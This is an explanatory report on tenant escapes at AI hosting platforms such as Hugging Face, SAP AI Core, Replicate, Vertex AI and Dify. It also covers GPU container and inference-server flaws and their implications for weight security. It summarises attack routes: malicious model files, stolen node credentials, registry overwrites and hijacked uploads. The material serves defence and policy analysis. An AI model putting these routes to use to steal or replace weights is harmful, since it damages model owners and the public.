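# What break-ins between customers on AI hosting platforms imply for storing sensitive and frontier model weights

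## How do AI platforms host many customers' models, and what is a tenant escape?

An AI hosting platform stores and runs machine-learning models for many customers on infrastructure it operates. Each customer, called a tenant, uploads its own model or picks a public one, sends it inputs over the internet and pays for the computing. Hugging Face is one of the best-known platforms, and the large cloud companies sell similar services. Sharing hardware saves money because models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are expensive and often sit idle when they serve only one customer. It also puts different customers' files on the same machines, separated mostly by software. Security researchers have repeatedly got past that software; Wiz, a cloud-security company, did so on Hugging Face by uploading a malicious model. What such break-ins imply for valuable models depends on what an intruding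 tenant can reach and on how closely these platforms resemble the ones that run the most valuable models.

### Weights, inference and adapters

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. A large language model has billions of them. Running the finished model on new input is called inference. The program cuts the input text into tokens (words or pieces of words), passes them through the weights layer by layer, and produces the answer one token at a time. *LLMs in Cloud*, a survey by Noor, Rafee and colleagues (2026), notes that the processor must load all the weights again for every new token.

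That constant reading limits what encryption can do. Encryption protects weights in storage and on the network, but inference needs the plaintext, as Li, Ma and Yan (2026) point out in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*. Confidential computing, in which hardware shields data from the machine's operator during use, protects the plaintext better but does not eliminate it.

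Model weights are also expensive to produce. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American policy research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids the training cost but still needs the model's architecture, which he may be able to infer from the structure of the weights, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

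An owner cannot disable stolen weights the way a company can change a stolen password. The thief can run them on machines where the owner cannot monitor use or close an account, and can pass on any number of copies. RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time; its references are to a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

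Many customers never train a full model. They start from an existing one and train an adapter, a small file of extra weights that suits the larger model to their task. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. If x is the input to one layer and W that layer's table of weights, the layer normally computes xW. With an adapter, in the notation of *InfiniLoRA* (2026), it computes

y′ = xW + xAB

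where A and B are two thin tables whose shared dimension, the rank, is typically 32 to 128. Suppose W measures 4,096 by 4,096, or nearly 16.8 million numbers. At rank 32, A and B together hold about 262,000 numbers, some 1.6 per cent as many. One copy of the base model can therefore serve many customers. The GPU computes xW for a whole batch of requests at once and adds to each the xAB of the customer who sent it. An adapter is useless without its base, but where the base is public, as in the service that Li and colleagues built, a thief can simply download it. The adapter then carries everything the customer paid for.

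### One private model from upload to answer

A company might train a private model with eight billion weights on its own records. At two bytes per weight, the file is 16 gigabytes. The company uploads it to the platform, which keeps it in an object store, a service that stores files by name and sends them over the network to any program with a valid credential. The store normally encrypts the file on disk but decrypts it for every authorised request, so a thief with a valid credential receives the readable version.

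Weights need a program to load them, and the platform keeps these programs as container images in a container registry. Some customers supply their own image with the weights packed inside, so the registry holds a second copy of the model.

When a request calls for the model, the platform's scheduling software picks a worker machine with a free GPU. The worker fetches the image from the registry and the weights from the object store. It may keep both on its local disk because fetching them again is slow. Noor and colleagues put the delay of a cold start at tens of seconds to minutes. The program then reads the weights into the machine's main memory and copies them into GPU memory, where they stay. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), which proposes scrambling the layout of that memory, notes that the weights remain there unencrypted for as long as the service runs. They are also stored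 in large contiguous blocks and in a predictable order, so someone who captured the raw bytes could reconstruct the model.

A prompt from the customer's user takes a shorter route. A gateway checks the access key and forwards the prompt to the worker, which runs it through the weights and returns the answer. While doing this, the worker keeps intermediate results from the conversation so far in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again.

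So the company's one model is readable on the worker's disk, in its main memory and in its GPU memory, and the object store and perhaps the registry will return it on request. There may also be other copies. RAND lists additional, less secure copies among the ways around a security system, and the speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the site of the research organisation FAR.AI, says that AI developers' researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops.

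Almost none of this requires breaking encryption, because an attacker can use the worker's own credentials. The worker needs permission to read from the object store and the registry, so its credentials must be available to it in a configuration file, in a "secret" that the cluster software passes to the program, or through the machine's identity with the cloud provider. AWS's *Tenant Isolation*, Amazon's guidance for its cloud customers, warns that an attacker who gains access to one host can retrieve all the secrets, configuration data and storage volumes on it. The attacker can also impersonate the agent through which the cluster controls that host, and then move beyond it. The damage depends on how narrowly the platform set the worker's permissions. If the credential opens the whole store rather than one customer's folder, every model in the store is at risk instead of just one.

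### What separates one tenant from another

The most common boundary between tenants is the container, which NIST (2017), the American standards agency, defines as a form of operating-system virtualisation combined with software packaging. Each container has its own view of files and processes, but all the containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory and devices, so a flaw in the kernel weakens the isolation of every tenant on that machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a separate layer, the hypervisor, isolates it from the others on the same hardware. Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy*, part of the official documentation of the most widely used cluster software, therefore rates containers as the weaker boundary and recommends adding a sandbox, a further layer of isolation, wherever customers can run code that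 the operator does not trust.

Many AI platforms let customers supply their own programs, and some model file formats can carry code that runs when the platform loads the file. An attacker may therefore need only an ordinary account to run code inside the platform.

Kubernetes manages a group of machines as a single cluster, in which a control plane directs the worker machines, called nodes. The operator can divide a cluster into namespaces, one per tenant, and attach access rules to each. These divisions are administrative, and every workload in the cluster can still communicate with every other, over unencrypted connections, unless the operator forbids it. Giving each tenant its own nodes helps, but the documentation calls the risk of disclosure only "slightly lower", since the nodes still share a control plane. AWS considers the cluster the only construct that provides a strong security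 boundary. Giving each tenant a separate cluster is expensive, however, and leaves some machines overloaded while others sit idle, which is the waste that sharing was meant to avoid.

These boundaries do not always separate customers' adapters. When one serving program handles a batch of requests from several customers, it holds their adapters in the same GPU memory, as *InfiniLoRA* describes. No container or virtual machine separates the adapters there, so keeping them apart depends on the serving program's own bookkeeping.

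A tenant escape happens when an attacker gets from one tenant's space into another tenant's, or into the platform's own systems. In a container escape, an attacker breaks out of a container onto the host machine. This does not lead to a tenant escape if the host runs only the attacker's own workloads and holds no useful credentials. A tenant escape can also happen without a container escape, through a credential that grants too much access or a registry open to everyone.

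What the intruder can do next varies, though accounts of such incidents often call all of it "access". He may be able to read another tenant's weights, which requires read permission on some copy of them, and that loss is permanent. He may be able to replace the weights, which requires write permission on the object store or the registry. The victim's users then receive answers from a model the attacker chose, or the victim's machines run his code. Restoring the original file fixes the model, provided somebody notices the change. He may also be able to read the prompts that other tenants' users send, which can expose medical or business records even if the weights are not stolen. Prompts can leak through shared machinery even without a break-in. Noor and colleagues list cross-tenant prompt leakage among the hazards of sharing key-value caches. Because each of these abilities depends on different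 permissions, proof that an intruder had one is weak evidence that he had the others.

### Three classes of weights and five places to run them

The harm from a theft depends on whose weights are stolen. Losing a *customer adapter* mainly harms the customer who trained it, although the adapter may encode some of the private data used in training. A *proprietary full model* can be a company's entire product, which a competitor with a copy could offer at negligible cost, as Jain and colleagues note. The theft of a *frontier model*, one of the most capable in existence, concerns the public as well as the owner, because whoever holds the weights can use the model without restriction. RAND put the size of frontier weights at terabytes in 2024 and expected it to grow, which makes a full copy slower to move and easier to detect than an adapter.

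Owners of any of these can choose among several hosting arrangements, which differ in who operates the machines and who else is on them.

| Arrangement | Who operates the machines | Who else is on them |
|---|---|---|
| Shared platform | The platform | Other tenants, often on the same worker |
| Dedicated machines at a provider | The provider | No other tenant on the worker, though control systems may serve everyone |
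| The owner's own cloud account | The cloud company runs the hardware, the owner most of the software | Other cloud customers, usually behind a virtual-machine boundary |
| The developer's own serving stack | The developer, on its own or rented hardware | Users who send prompts and sometimes fine-tuning data |
| A customer's premises | The customer | The customer's staff and contractors |

A serving stack is all the software and hardware that turns a user's request into a model's answer. A company may offer both dedicated and shared serving. At the time of Wiz's research, Hugging Face sold dedicated infrastructure called Inference Endpoints and also offered a shared service for trying out models. According to RAND, the developer of a frontier model must protect its weights during training, research and internal use as well as during serving.

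### RAND's five Security Levels

Whether a hosting arrangement is safe enough depends on who is attacking it. RAND's study grades the protection of weights on a scale from SL1 to SL5 and defines each level by the strongest attacker that a system at that level can probably stop.

| Level | The attacker it assumes |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who spray attacks at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts |
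| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in the handful of operations they rank highest |

RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart the attackers its level is defined against, but for SL5 it says only that a system could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority state operations. RAND based the scale on interviews with about thirty experts, who largely agreed about the first two levels and disagreed about the last two. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach, but it is still used as a target. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and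 colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for it, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for purpose-built facilities.

A security level applies to the whole system around the weights, including the boundary between tenants. RAND stresses that investing against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. A platform that completely isolated its tenants from one another would still fall short of SL3 if a single disgruntled administrator could copy the object store.

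## What did researchers reach when they broke out of AI platforms?

In 2024 two security companies published four reports of getting past the isolation on AI platforms. Wiz reported on Hugging Face, Replicate (where developers publish and run models) and AI Core (the AI service of the German software company SAP). Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, reported on Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and serving models. Two more reports followed in June 2026, one on Vertex AI and one on Dify, a platform for building AI applications.

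Between them, the researchers reached prompts, training data, credentials, container images and, on Vertex AI, trained weights. None of them publicly showed a copy of another customer's weights. They often tested on their own accounts, so most claims about other customers' models are based on what the researchers' permissions would have allowed them to do.

### Hugging Face and SAP: from one container to the cluster

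Wiz ran its own code inside Hugging Face's shared service for trying out models, in work that Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiz Discovers Flaws in GenAI Models Enabling Customer Data Theft* covered in April 2024. Many models on the platform used Python's pickle format, which can carry code. Hugging Face scanned uploads and put warnings on dangerous ones, but it still ran them because so many of its users depended on the format. Wiz uploaded an altered copy of GPT-2, an old public language model, as a private model and requested an answer from it. The service then loaded the file, which started Wiz's code.

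The Hugging Face container ran in a Kubernetes cluster on Amazon's cloud. Amazon gives each machine a metadata service, from which programs on that machine can get its identity and credentials. Hugging Face had not blocked containers from using this service, so Wiz could act as the node, or machine, that its container ran on. Wiz then listed the cluster's workloads, read secrets, and showed that those secrets let it move further through the cluster.

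Wiz concluded that it could have reached other customers' models. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Wiz did not identify the secrets or say what each one unlocked, and it did not report opening or changing anyone else's weights. In its summary, Wiz also credits container-escape techniques, but the route it describes in detail went through the node's identity. A kernel patch would not have blocked that route. Wiz recommended cutting containers off from the metadata service.

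Wiz also tested Spaces, where customers host small AI applications. A customer supplies instructions for building a container image, and Hugging Face builds the image and runs it. The running application was in what Wiz called a "quite restrictive and isolated" environment, but code that ran during the build could connect to an internal container registry that also held other customers' images. The registry's access rules were loose enough for Wiz to download or overwrite all of them.

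An attacker with that access could have made other customers' applications run his program. He could have taken or replaced weights only if customers had packed them into their images, and Wiz did not report what the images contained. In its incident database, Wiz calls the resulting attack on customers theoretical. It advised requiring a login even for internal registries.

Wiz's *SAPwned*, published on 17 July 2024, went further. The researchers started as an ordinary customer with basic permissions on SAP's AI Core. They needed no vulnerability to run code there, because AI Core runs customers' training jobs. SAP restricted that code more carefully than Hugging Face did. It refused containers that asked for administrator rights, and it kept customers' containers off the internal network with a proxy, a program that inspects traffic and blocks what the rules forbid. But SAP's filter missed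 two configuration options, which Wiz used to get round the proxy.

Much of the network behind the proxy could be accessed without a password. Wiz found six file shares that anyone on the network could open, with code and training datasets sorted into folders by customer number. A logging service exposed its own cloud keys. The most damaging find was an old deployment server, used to install software on the cluster, that accepted instructions from anyone. Wiz used read access to this server to obtain credentials for SAP's container registry and its store of software builds, and write access to give itself administrator rights over the entire cluster.

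Wiz then retrieved, in plain text, the credentials that its own AI Core account had stored for Amazon's cloud, SAP's database service and an outside container image registry. An intruder could have retrieved any other customer's credentials the same way and used them to reach systems well outside AI Core. Wiz also found a key with write access to SAP's container images on Google's registry.

Wiz wrote that an attacker with these rights "could" steal models and manipulate their answers. This too is an inference, since Wiz did not report opening a customer's model, but it is much better supported than the one about Hugging Face. A cluster administrator can enter any customer's running containers and read the weights there. Wiz also saw other customers' files in its listings, while at Hugging Face it did not report seeing other customers' models listed.

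SAP needed two attempts to fix the problem. Wiz reported its findings on 25 January 2024, and SAP fixed the first vulnerability and changed the exposed secrets on 16 February. On 28 February, Wiz reported that it had bypassed the fix using two new vulnerabilities. SAP finished the repairs on 15 May. Wiz judged that passwords on the internal services would have reduced a complete takeover to a minor incident, since the proxy was the only serious obstacle it had met.

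### Replicate: prompts and answers in a shared queue

Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes a narrower break-in at Replicate, which runs models in containers that customers build with its packaging tool. Wiz built a container with hostile code in it, and Replicate ran it. The container lacked the privileges for an easy escape to the host machine and had no credential for the cluster's control plane.

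Replicate ran each model beside a trusted program called the director, whose container was the weak point. The director gave the model its instructions and handled all communication with the rest of the platform. The two had separate processes but shared a network, and the director's traffic was unencrypted, so Wiz could watch it. Wiz found that the director had an open, logged-in connection to a central queue that managed requests and answers for many customers. It could insert its own commands into that connection without learning the queue's password.

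To prove that this attack worked across customers, Wiz picked out a request from a second account it owned. It received the prompt and the model's answer, and showed that it could change the answer. Nothing in Wiz's report suggests that a stranger's request would have behaved differently, so the evidence on prompts and outputs is about as strong as ethical testing can produce. Wiz also inferred that an attacker could have queried customers' private models.

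None of this exposed model weights. Each item in the queue named the model to use but did not contain it, and altering an answer on its way to the user does not change the model.

In *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, three Replicate staff members (nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, 2024) explained how the gap arose. They knew that internal traffic needed encryption but believed that network isolation gave them time to add it, and they missed that the model and the director shared a network. Wiz advised Replicate to remove privileged network access from all model containers, and Replicate did so in less than a day, on 2 February 2024, just over two weeks after Wiz's first report. By 20 February it had encrypted all internal traffic from those containers.

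*Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, the slides from a 2025 Black Hat talk by Wiz's Hillai Ben-Sasson, shows the researchers reaching the queue again by a different route. They escaped from a container to the host machine and found a password there. As before, they could have interfered with prompts and answers for public and private models.

### Vertex AI: copied weights

Unit 42's findings on Vertex AI are the only 2024 findings in which researchers demonstrably took trained models. Its report *ModeLeak*, which The Hacker News (2024) covered that November, describes two vulnerabilities. Both involve a customer's "project", Google Cloud's unit for that customer's resources, and a matching project that Google creates and runs behind the scenes to train and serve the customer's models.

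One vulnerability was in custom training jobs, which let customers run their own code during training. Google ran these jobs under an account that could have far more rights than the person who started them. A user whose only permission was to create such a job could read, write and delete everything in the project's storage and read all its database tables. Unit 42 also used the vulnerability to download container images from internal Google repositories that its original account could not open, but it could not establish how far that access extended.

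To exploit the other vulnerability, Unit 42 deployed a poisoned model in a test project. The account that served the model had read-only access to the cluster, but this was enough to copy the container images of every model deployed in the project, including other teams' models, and then the trained models themselves. The copies included adapters for large language models. Google's console offers no way to export a tuned language model, but the account could read the storage that held the adapter files.

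All these weights belonged to one customer, Unit 42's own company. Unit 42 warns that an employee could download a poisoned model from a public repository and deploy it next to their company's valuable ones. Hosting on machines that no other customer uses would not help, because the attacker gets in through a model the victim deployed. Google fixed both issues. Unit 42 recommends letting very few people deploy models into a project that holds sensitive ones.

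*Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, June 2026), another Unit 42 report, describes an attack between customers that exploited a flaw in the software library used to upload models to Vertex AI. If a customer did not choose a storage location, the library derived a default name from the customer's project ID and region. It checked whether a location with that name existed, but not who owned it. An attacker who had claimed the name first would receive the upload. The attacker could then read the model and also replace it before Vertex AI collected it, and the victim would deploy the replacement.

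When Hadad tested the whole sequence, the attacker's code ran inside Google's serving infrastructure. The test model was only 601 bytes, but a larger one would also have gone to the attacker's storage. The attack worked only on customers who relied on the default name and had not yet used it in that region, and the attacker had roughly two and a half seconds to make the swap. Hadad confirmed the flaw in two versions of the library.

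Once the replaced model was running, it could obtain the credential of a Google service account with the same name as the read-only account in the 2024 research. That credential again gave access to files from other deployments in the same Google-run project, including a complete model with trained weights. Hadad does not say whether Google's 2024 repairs had left some of that access in place or a later change had restored it.

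Google gave the report its highest severity rating. On 31 March 2026, less than four weeks after Hadad reported the flaw, Google added a random element to the default name, and on 15 April it added the missing ownership check. Both fixes concern the upload, and Hadad does not say whether Google also narrowed the service account's permissions.

### Dify: chats and documents

Dify's customers mostly build chatbots and automated workflows on top of models. The software is open source, and a company can run it on its own server, but Dify also offers a cloud version that many customers share. *DifyTap* (Shani and Zaban, 2026), research for Zafran Security, reported four flaws. Three of them broke the separation between customers in the cloud version.

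The worst of the Dify flaws for customers was in the monitoring function. A developer can have Dify copy an application's messages to an outside monitoring service, but Dify did not check that the person who set this up belonged to the tenant that owned the application. Anyone with an account could have received a copy of every message and answer in any publicly accessible application until someone noticed. NVD's *CVE-2026-41949* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, notes that anyone could open a Dify account for free. It describes a related flaw in document previews, which showed the first 3,000 characters of any uploaded document to any user who had the file's identifier. Identifiers are hard to guess, so an attacker would first have had to obtain one elsewhere.

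The flaw with the highest severity score, 9.4 out of 10, let someone without an account send requests to the internal service that runs Dify's plugins, but Shani and Zaban could obtain little more than performance data that way. They still considered it a fundamental design fault, because the same route might expose any function that Dify later added to the service. The fourth flaw exposed users' files only to others in the same tenant. None of the four flaws gave access to model weights.

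Zafran stated that Dify version 1.14.2, released on 19 May 2026, fixed all four flaws. The Hacker News (2026) and Tarre (2026), in *Dify flaws expose cross-tenant AI data, Zafran says*, reported that it fixed three and that the plugin flaw would be fixed in the next version. Dify (2026) confirmed on 25 June that 1.14.2 contained most of the fixes and that the rest would follow. Zafran had therefore published the details of a flaw that some users could not yet remove by updating. SecurityWeek's *Data Exposure Flaws Threaten Dify AI Platform Used by 1 Million Apps* advised them to block it with firewall rules until then.

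### The cases side by side

In the table, "inferred" means that the researchers held permissions that would probably have allowed the act but did not report carrying it out.

| Case and publication | Entry | What failed | What the researchers demonstrated | Other customers' weights | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, April 2024 | Malicious model file; code in an application build | Containers could take on the node's identity; loose access rules on a shared registry | Cluster secrets; permission to read and overwrite shared images | Reading and replacing inferred | Wiz advised blocking the metadata service and requiring registry logins; Hugging Face adopted continuous scanning |
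| Replicate, May 2024 | Malicious model container | Network shared with a trusted program; unencrypted traffic | Prompt read and answer altered, on Wiz's second account | Neither | Network privileges removed 2 February 2024, traffic encrypted by 20 February |
| SAP AI Core, July 2024 | Ordinary training job | Proxy rules; internal services without passwords | Administrator rights over the cluster; listings of customers' files | Reading and replacing inferred, on strong grounds | Complete on 15 May 2024, after Wiz got past a first repair |
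| Vertex AI, November 2024 | Custom training job; poisoned model in the customer's own project | Service accounts with too many rights | All deployed models and adapters in a test project copied | Neither; the weights belonged to the same customer | Google fixed both issues |
| Vertex AI, June 2026 | Upload diverted to an outsider's storage | No ownership check in the upload library | Model intercepted and replaced in a test; weights from other deployments read | Both demonstrated, on test models | 31 March and 15 April 2026 |
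| Dify, June 2026 | Free account, or none | Missing permission checks | Routes to other tenants' chats and document previews | Neither | Three flaws in version 1.14.2, the fourth in the next release |

### Do the cases share a cause?

Wiz attributes its three findings to one root cause, which is that AI platforms run their customers' code by design. On most online services, an attacker must find a flaw before he can run a program on the company's machines. Broad credentials, internal networks without passwords and registries shared by many customers then let an attacker on an AI platform turn a small foothold into wide access.

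Hugging Face's Spaces provide something close to a controlled comparison, because Wiz ran its own code there twice, once in the finished application and once during the build. Wiz could reach nothing further from the finished application, which was well isolated, but it could reach every image in the registry from the build. The platform ran a customer's code in both places, so the difference came from what that code could reach. Replicate supports the same reading. Wiz's container had no credential for the cluster's control plane and made no progress there, and Wiz succeeded only where the container shared a network with a trusted program.

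SAP AI Core and Hugging Face fit the whole explanation. Replicate also fits, except that customers shared a queue instead of a registry. The 2024 findings on Vertex AI fit the mechanism, because the platform ran custom code under accounts with too many permissions, but they demonstrated damage to models only within one customer's project.

Only the later stages of the 2026 attack on Vertex AI fit this pattern. The outsider exploited a missing ownership check to obtain and replace the model before any of his code had run on Google's machines. Stronger isolation for running models would not have protected the upload, but it might have limited what the replacement model did afterwards, as would a service account that could read only its own deployment.

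Dify does not fit this pattern because its flaws were ordinary web application errors. The application accepted an identifier from a user without checking whether the user was allowed to use it. Shani and Zaban did find one place where an attacker might have been able to run code. For about eighteen months, until December 2025, Dify opened customers' PDF files with a library that had a publicly known vulnerability. They did not show that anyone could take over Dify's servers that way.

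The narrower explanation is more useful, even though it misses one case altogether and half of another. Perfect containment of customers' code would have stopped Wiz at all three of its targets, but it would not have prevented the chat leak at Dify. A broader explanation, that some component trusted whoever managed to reach it, would cover all six cases, but it also applies to most break-ins anywhere and gives a defender little to act on.

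The failures were also less specific to AI than Wiz's explanation suggests. Wiz describes the open metadata service as a fairly common misconfiguration, or insecure default, in Amazon's Kubernetes service. The open file shares and the unprotected deployment server at SAP also came from default settings. But AI platforms do gather many companies' models, datasets and credentials in one place.

### Had anyone exploited the flaws?

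No platform or researcher reported finding an earlier attacker, but some of their statements are stronger than others, and in some cases nobody addressed the question. Replicate was the most direct, saying it had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the vulnerability or that anyone besides Wiz had known about it. It did not say which records it had searched, and an intruder who only watches traffic inside their own container may leave few traces in those records.

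Wiz wrote that the SAP flaws had compromised no customer data. Wiz had itself listed customers' files, so it presumably meant that nobody had misused the access. It did not say how it or SAP had checked. Unit 42 saw no exploitation of the 2026 upload flaw in the wild, according to The Hacker News' *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (2026). Google is better placed to know than an outside company, because a diverted upload would have gone to an attacker's account on Google's own cloud.

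Wiz's report on Hugging Face and Unit 42's 2024 report do not state whether attackers had exploited the flaws they describe. Dify's announcement told customers to update and did not mention exploitation. MITRE's *CVE-2026-41948* (2026), the official record of the plugin flaw, listed its exploitation status on 18 May 2026 as proof of concept, which means a working demonstration existed. All these statements concern particular flaws, not later events such as the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

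The platforms also made repairs and changed how they look for problems. Hugging Face announced a partnership with Wiz, the company that had found the flaws, and began using its products to scan for vulnerabilities and risky configurations. Unit 42 reported that, after a separate finding about AI agents on Vertex AI, Google had revised its documentation to explain which accounts and resources the platform uses.

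## Do the same weaknesses exist in software and chips that large providers also use?

Most of the 2024 break-ins exploited mistakes one company had made in setting up its own platform, such as SAP's unprotected deployment server. A more careful competitor could have avoided these mistakes. Flaws in shared components are harder to avoid, because many providers install the same container tools and serving programs and buy the same chips. A researcher can find such a flaw on their own machine, and the same flaw will exist at every provider that runs the same version, including those no researcher has tested. What an attacker could reach at those providers depends on what else they have put around the component.

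Wiz saw on the platforms that AI providers tend to run different customers' models in containers that share a GPU, and it wanted to know whether the GPU would leak one customer's data to another. It put that research aside when it found an easier target, the software that connects containers to the GPU. University researchers have since attacked GPU memory directly.

### Container software for GPUs

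The NVIDIA Container Toolkit lets a container use the host machine's GPU by placing the necessary driver files and devices inside the container as it starts. Part of this work runs on the host with high privileges, before all the container's restrictions are in force, so a mistake there can expose the whole machine. Wiz calls the toolkit the industry standard and estimated that its first flaw affected over 35 per cent of cloud environments. Wiz did not say how many of those let outsiders run containers.

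The first flaw, CVE-2024-0132, was a "time-of-check to time-of-use" error, in which a program checks something but acts on it later, when it may have changed. A malicious container image could exploit the gap to read the host's entire file system and then take control of the host. The attacker only needed to get the image onto the machine, and many AI platforms invite customers to supply their own. On other systems, the attacker would have to trick an employee into running an image from an untrusted source.

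NVIDIA released a patch on 26 September 2024, less than four weeks after Wiz's report. NVIDIA's security team then found that the patch was incomplete. Wiz withheld the technical details until version 1.17.4 fixed both the original flaw and the way around the patch.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a second escape, CVE-2025-23266, which Wiz reported in May 2025 at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin. A privileged helper program on the host accepted settings from the container image, so the image's author could run code on the host as administrator. Building such an image took only a three-line recipe. The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity, and NVIDIA published its fix on 15 July 2025. The toolkit's newer way of attaching GPUs, the Container Device Interface, had avoided the faulty code of 2024, but it did not protect versions older than 1.17.5 from this flaw.

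CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, knew of no exploitation as of 18 July, according to its assessment in MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025). That was only three days after the fix, so it is weak evidence about whether the flaw was exploited later.

An administrator of the host can read or replace the weights of every model on it. Wiz found that the 2024 flaw was exploitable at several cloud providers, and at some of them it could have led to the takeover of a whole cluster shared by many tenants. Wiz named two of the affected companies. At Replicate, the escape gave access to the shared queue of prompts and answers.

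The other was DigitalOcean, a public cloud company. Wiz researchers Ben-Sasson and Riancho escaped from a container on its Paperspace service and found credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines, according to their slides. The slides list models, source code and customers' secrets as accessible, but do not show the researchers opening another customer's weights. The same flaw exposed prompts at one company and probably models at the other because the two had left different credentials on their host machines.

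### One flaw in two deployments

Suppose a company keeps a private 16-gigabyte model on a provider's GPU server, and an attacker opens an account with the same provider. He submits a container image that exploits the 2024 toolkit flaw, which the provider has not yet patched.

In one deployment, the provider runs both customers' containers directly on the same server and gives each its own GPU. The toolkit runs on the server's operating system, so the attacker becomes administrator of the whole server. He can read the company's weights from the local disk and send them out in about two minutes at one gigabit per second. He can also overwrite them. The separate GPUs do not protect the weights, because they pass through a disk and main memory that he now controls. If the server's credentials give access to the whole object store, he can also take models that were never on this server.

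In the other deployment, each customer has a virtual machine with its own GPU, and the toolkit runs inside that virtual machine. The same image gives the attacker administrator access to a machine that holds only his own files. To reach the company's weights, he now needs a flaw in the hypervisor or a credential inside his virtual machine that works outside it. He is more likely to find the credential than the flaw if the provider runs all the virtual machines as nodes of one Kubernetes cluster, because each node needs some access to the control plane. Giving each customer a separate virtual machine stops this attack only if the provider also limits what each machine's credentials can do. As with the poisoned model on Vertex AI, this separation does not help if the company's own engineers run the malicious image.

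### Inference servers

An inference server is the program that loads a model and answers requests. An intruder can attack it by sending it requests, whereas attacking the toolkit requires getting his own container onto the machine. The server already has the weights in memory, so an intruder who takes it over can read them without escaping a container. If the server holds several customers' adapters, he can read all of those too.

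Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* reports three flaws in Triton, NVIDIA's open-source inference server, which runs models from many AI frameworks. One caused an error message to reveal the name of a private memory area. Another, a missing ownership check similar to the one in Google's upload library, let an outsider read and write that area. Wiz concluded that someone without an account could take over the server and steal its models. It described several ways to complete the takeover but published no further details, so outsiders cannot judge how reliable the last step is.

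Any Triton server older than version 25.07 was vulnerable if an attacker could send requests to it. Providers that blocked outsiders from its more specialised functions were safer. BeyondMachines' *Vulnerability chain in NVIDIA Triton Inference Server enables complete AI server takeover* recommends restricting the logging and shared-memory functions to authorised users. NVIDIA published the fix on 4 August 2025 in an advisory that, according to SecurityWeek's *Nvidia Triton Vulnerabilities Pose Big Risk to AI Models*, covered more than a dozen Triton flaws. The public vulnerability database GCVE (2025) records that CISA knew of no exploitation as of 6 August.

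The flaw in vLLM, a popular open-source server for large language models, required even less of the attacker. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* explains that an attacker could send a link to a malicious video, which the server would fetch and decode. A memory error in the decoding software could then let the attacker run commands on the server. Operating systems normally make such errors hard to exploit by placing data at random addresses. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, however, an error message disclosed one of these addresses, which reduced the guesses an attacker needed from four billion to about eight.

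The attack affected only servers running a video model, on vLLM versions from 0.8.3 up to the fix in 0.14.1. GitLab's February advisory, *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), notes that a default vLLM installation requires no login. Turning on access keys did not prevent the attack, because one route into the server processed the request before checking the key, according to OSV's *vLLM has RCE In Video Processing*.

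Red Hat, which sells Linux and AI-serving software to companies, rated the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10 and listed three of its AI products among those the flaw could affect. It offered no workaround that met its standards, so the remedy was to update. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) lists no known exploitation as of 3 February, the day after publication.

The vLLM flaw matters more for valuable models than its narrow conditions suggest. A company that runs only its own model on unshared machines has no hostile tenants to fear, but it still accepts input from users, and a flaw of this kind gives one of them a way to reach the weights. Neither Wiz nor the vLLM advisories report anyone copying a model this way, so the risk of theft is inferred from the attacker's control of the server.

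### Leaks between virtual machines

The virtual machine in the second deployment is only as secure as the hypervisor beneath it. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security, calls the hypervisor a single point of failure because an attacker who escapes from one virtual machine may control every other one on the same hardware. Past escapes exploited errors in QEMU, a program that imitates hardware for virtual machines, including errors in its imitations of a graphics card and a network card.

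*Breaking Isolation* (2025) shows how an attacker who already has a hypervisor flaw can get more out of it. The host can read a virtual machine's memory, so the attacker can prepare data in his own virtual machine and use the flaw to make the host act on it, instead of having to find suitable data in the host's memory, which his virtual machine cannot freely read. If he succeeds, he can read other tenants' weights wherever the host can read their memory.

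Processors can leak data even when the hypervisor has no bugs. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions come next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but running those instructions can still leave traces in the cache, its small, fast memory. Spectre-type attacks recover secrets from those traces.

*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes an attempt at such an attack on TDX, Intel's version of confidential computing for virtual machines. The researchers wrote code that should have let a shielded virtual machine read the hypervisor's memory. The code leaked nothing because, as Intel confirmed, the processor stops speculative execution when it switches into a virtual machine. This result rules out only this route on Intel's design, and other possible leaks would need their own tests.

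### Bit flips in GPU memory

Memory chips store each bit as a small electrical charge, in cells arranged in rows. If a program activates one row repeatedly in quick succession, charge can leak from the neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. Researchers have used this attack, called Rowhammer, against computers' main memory for over a decade. On a GPU, the attacker needs permission to run their own code but no special privileges.

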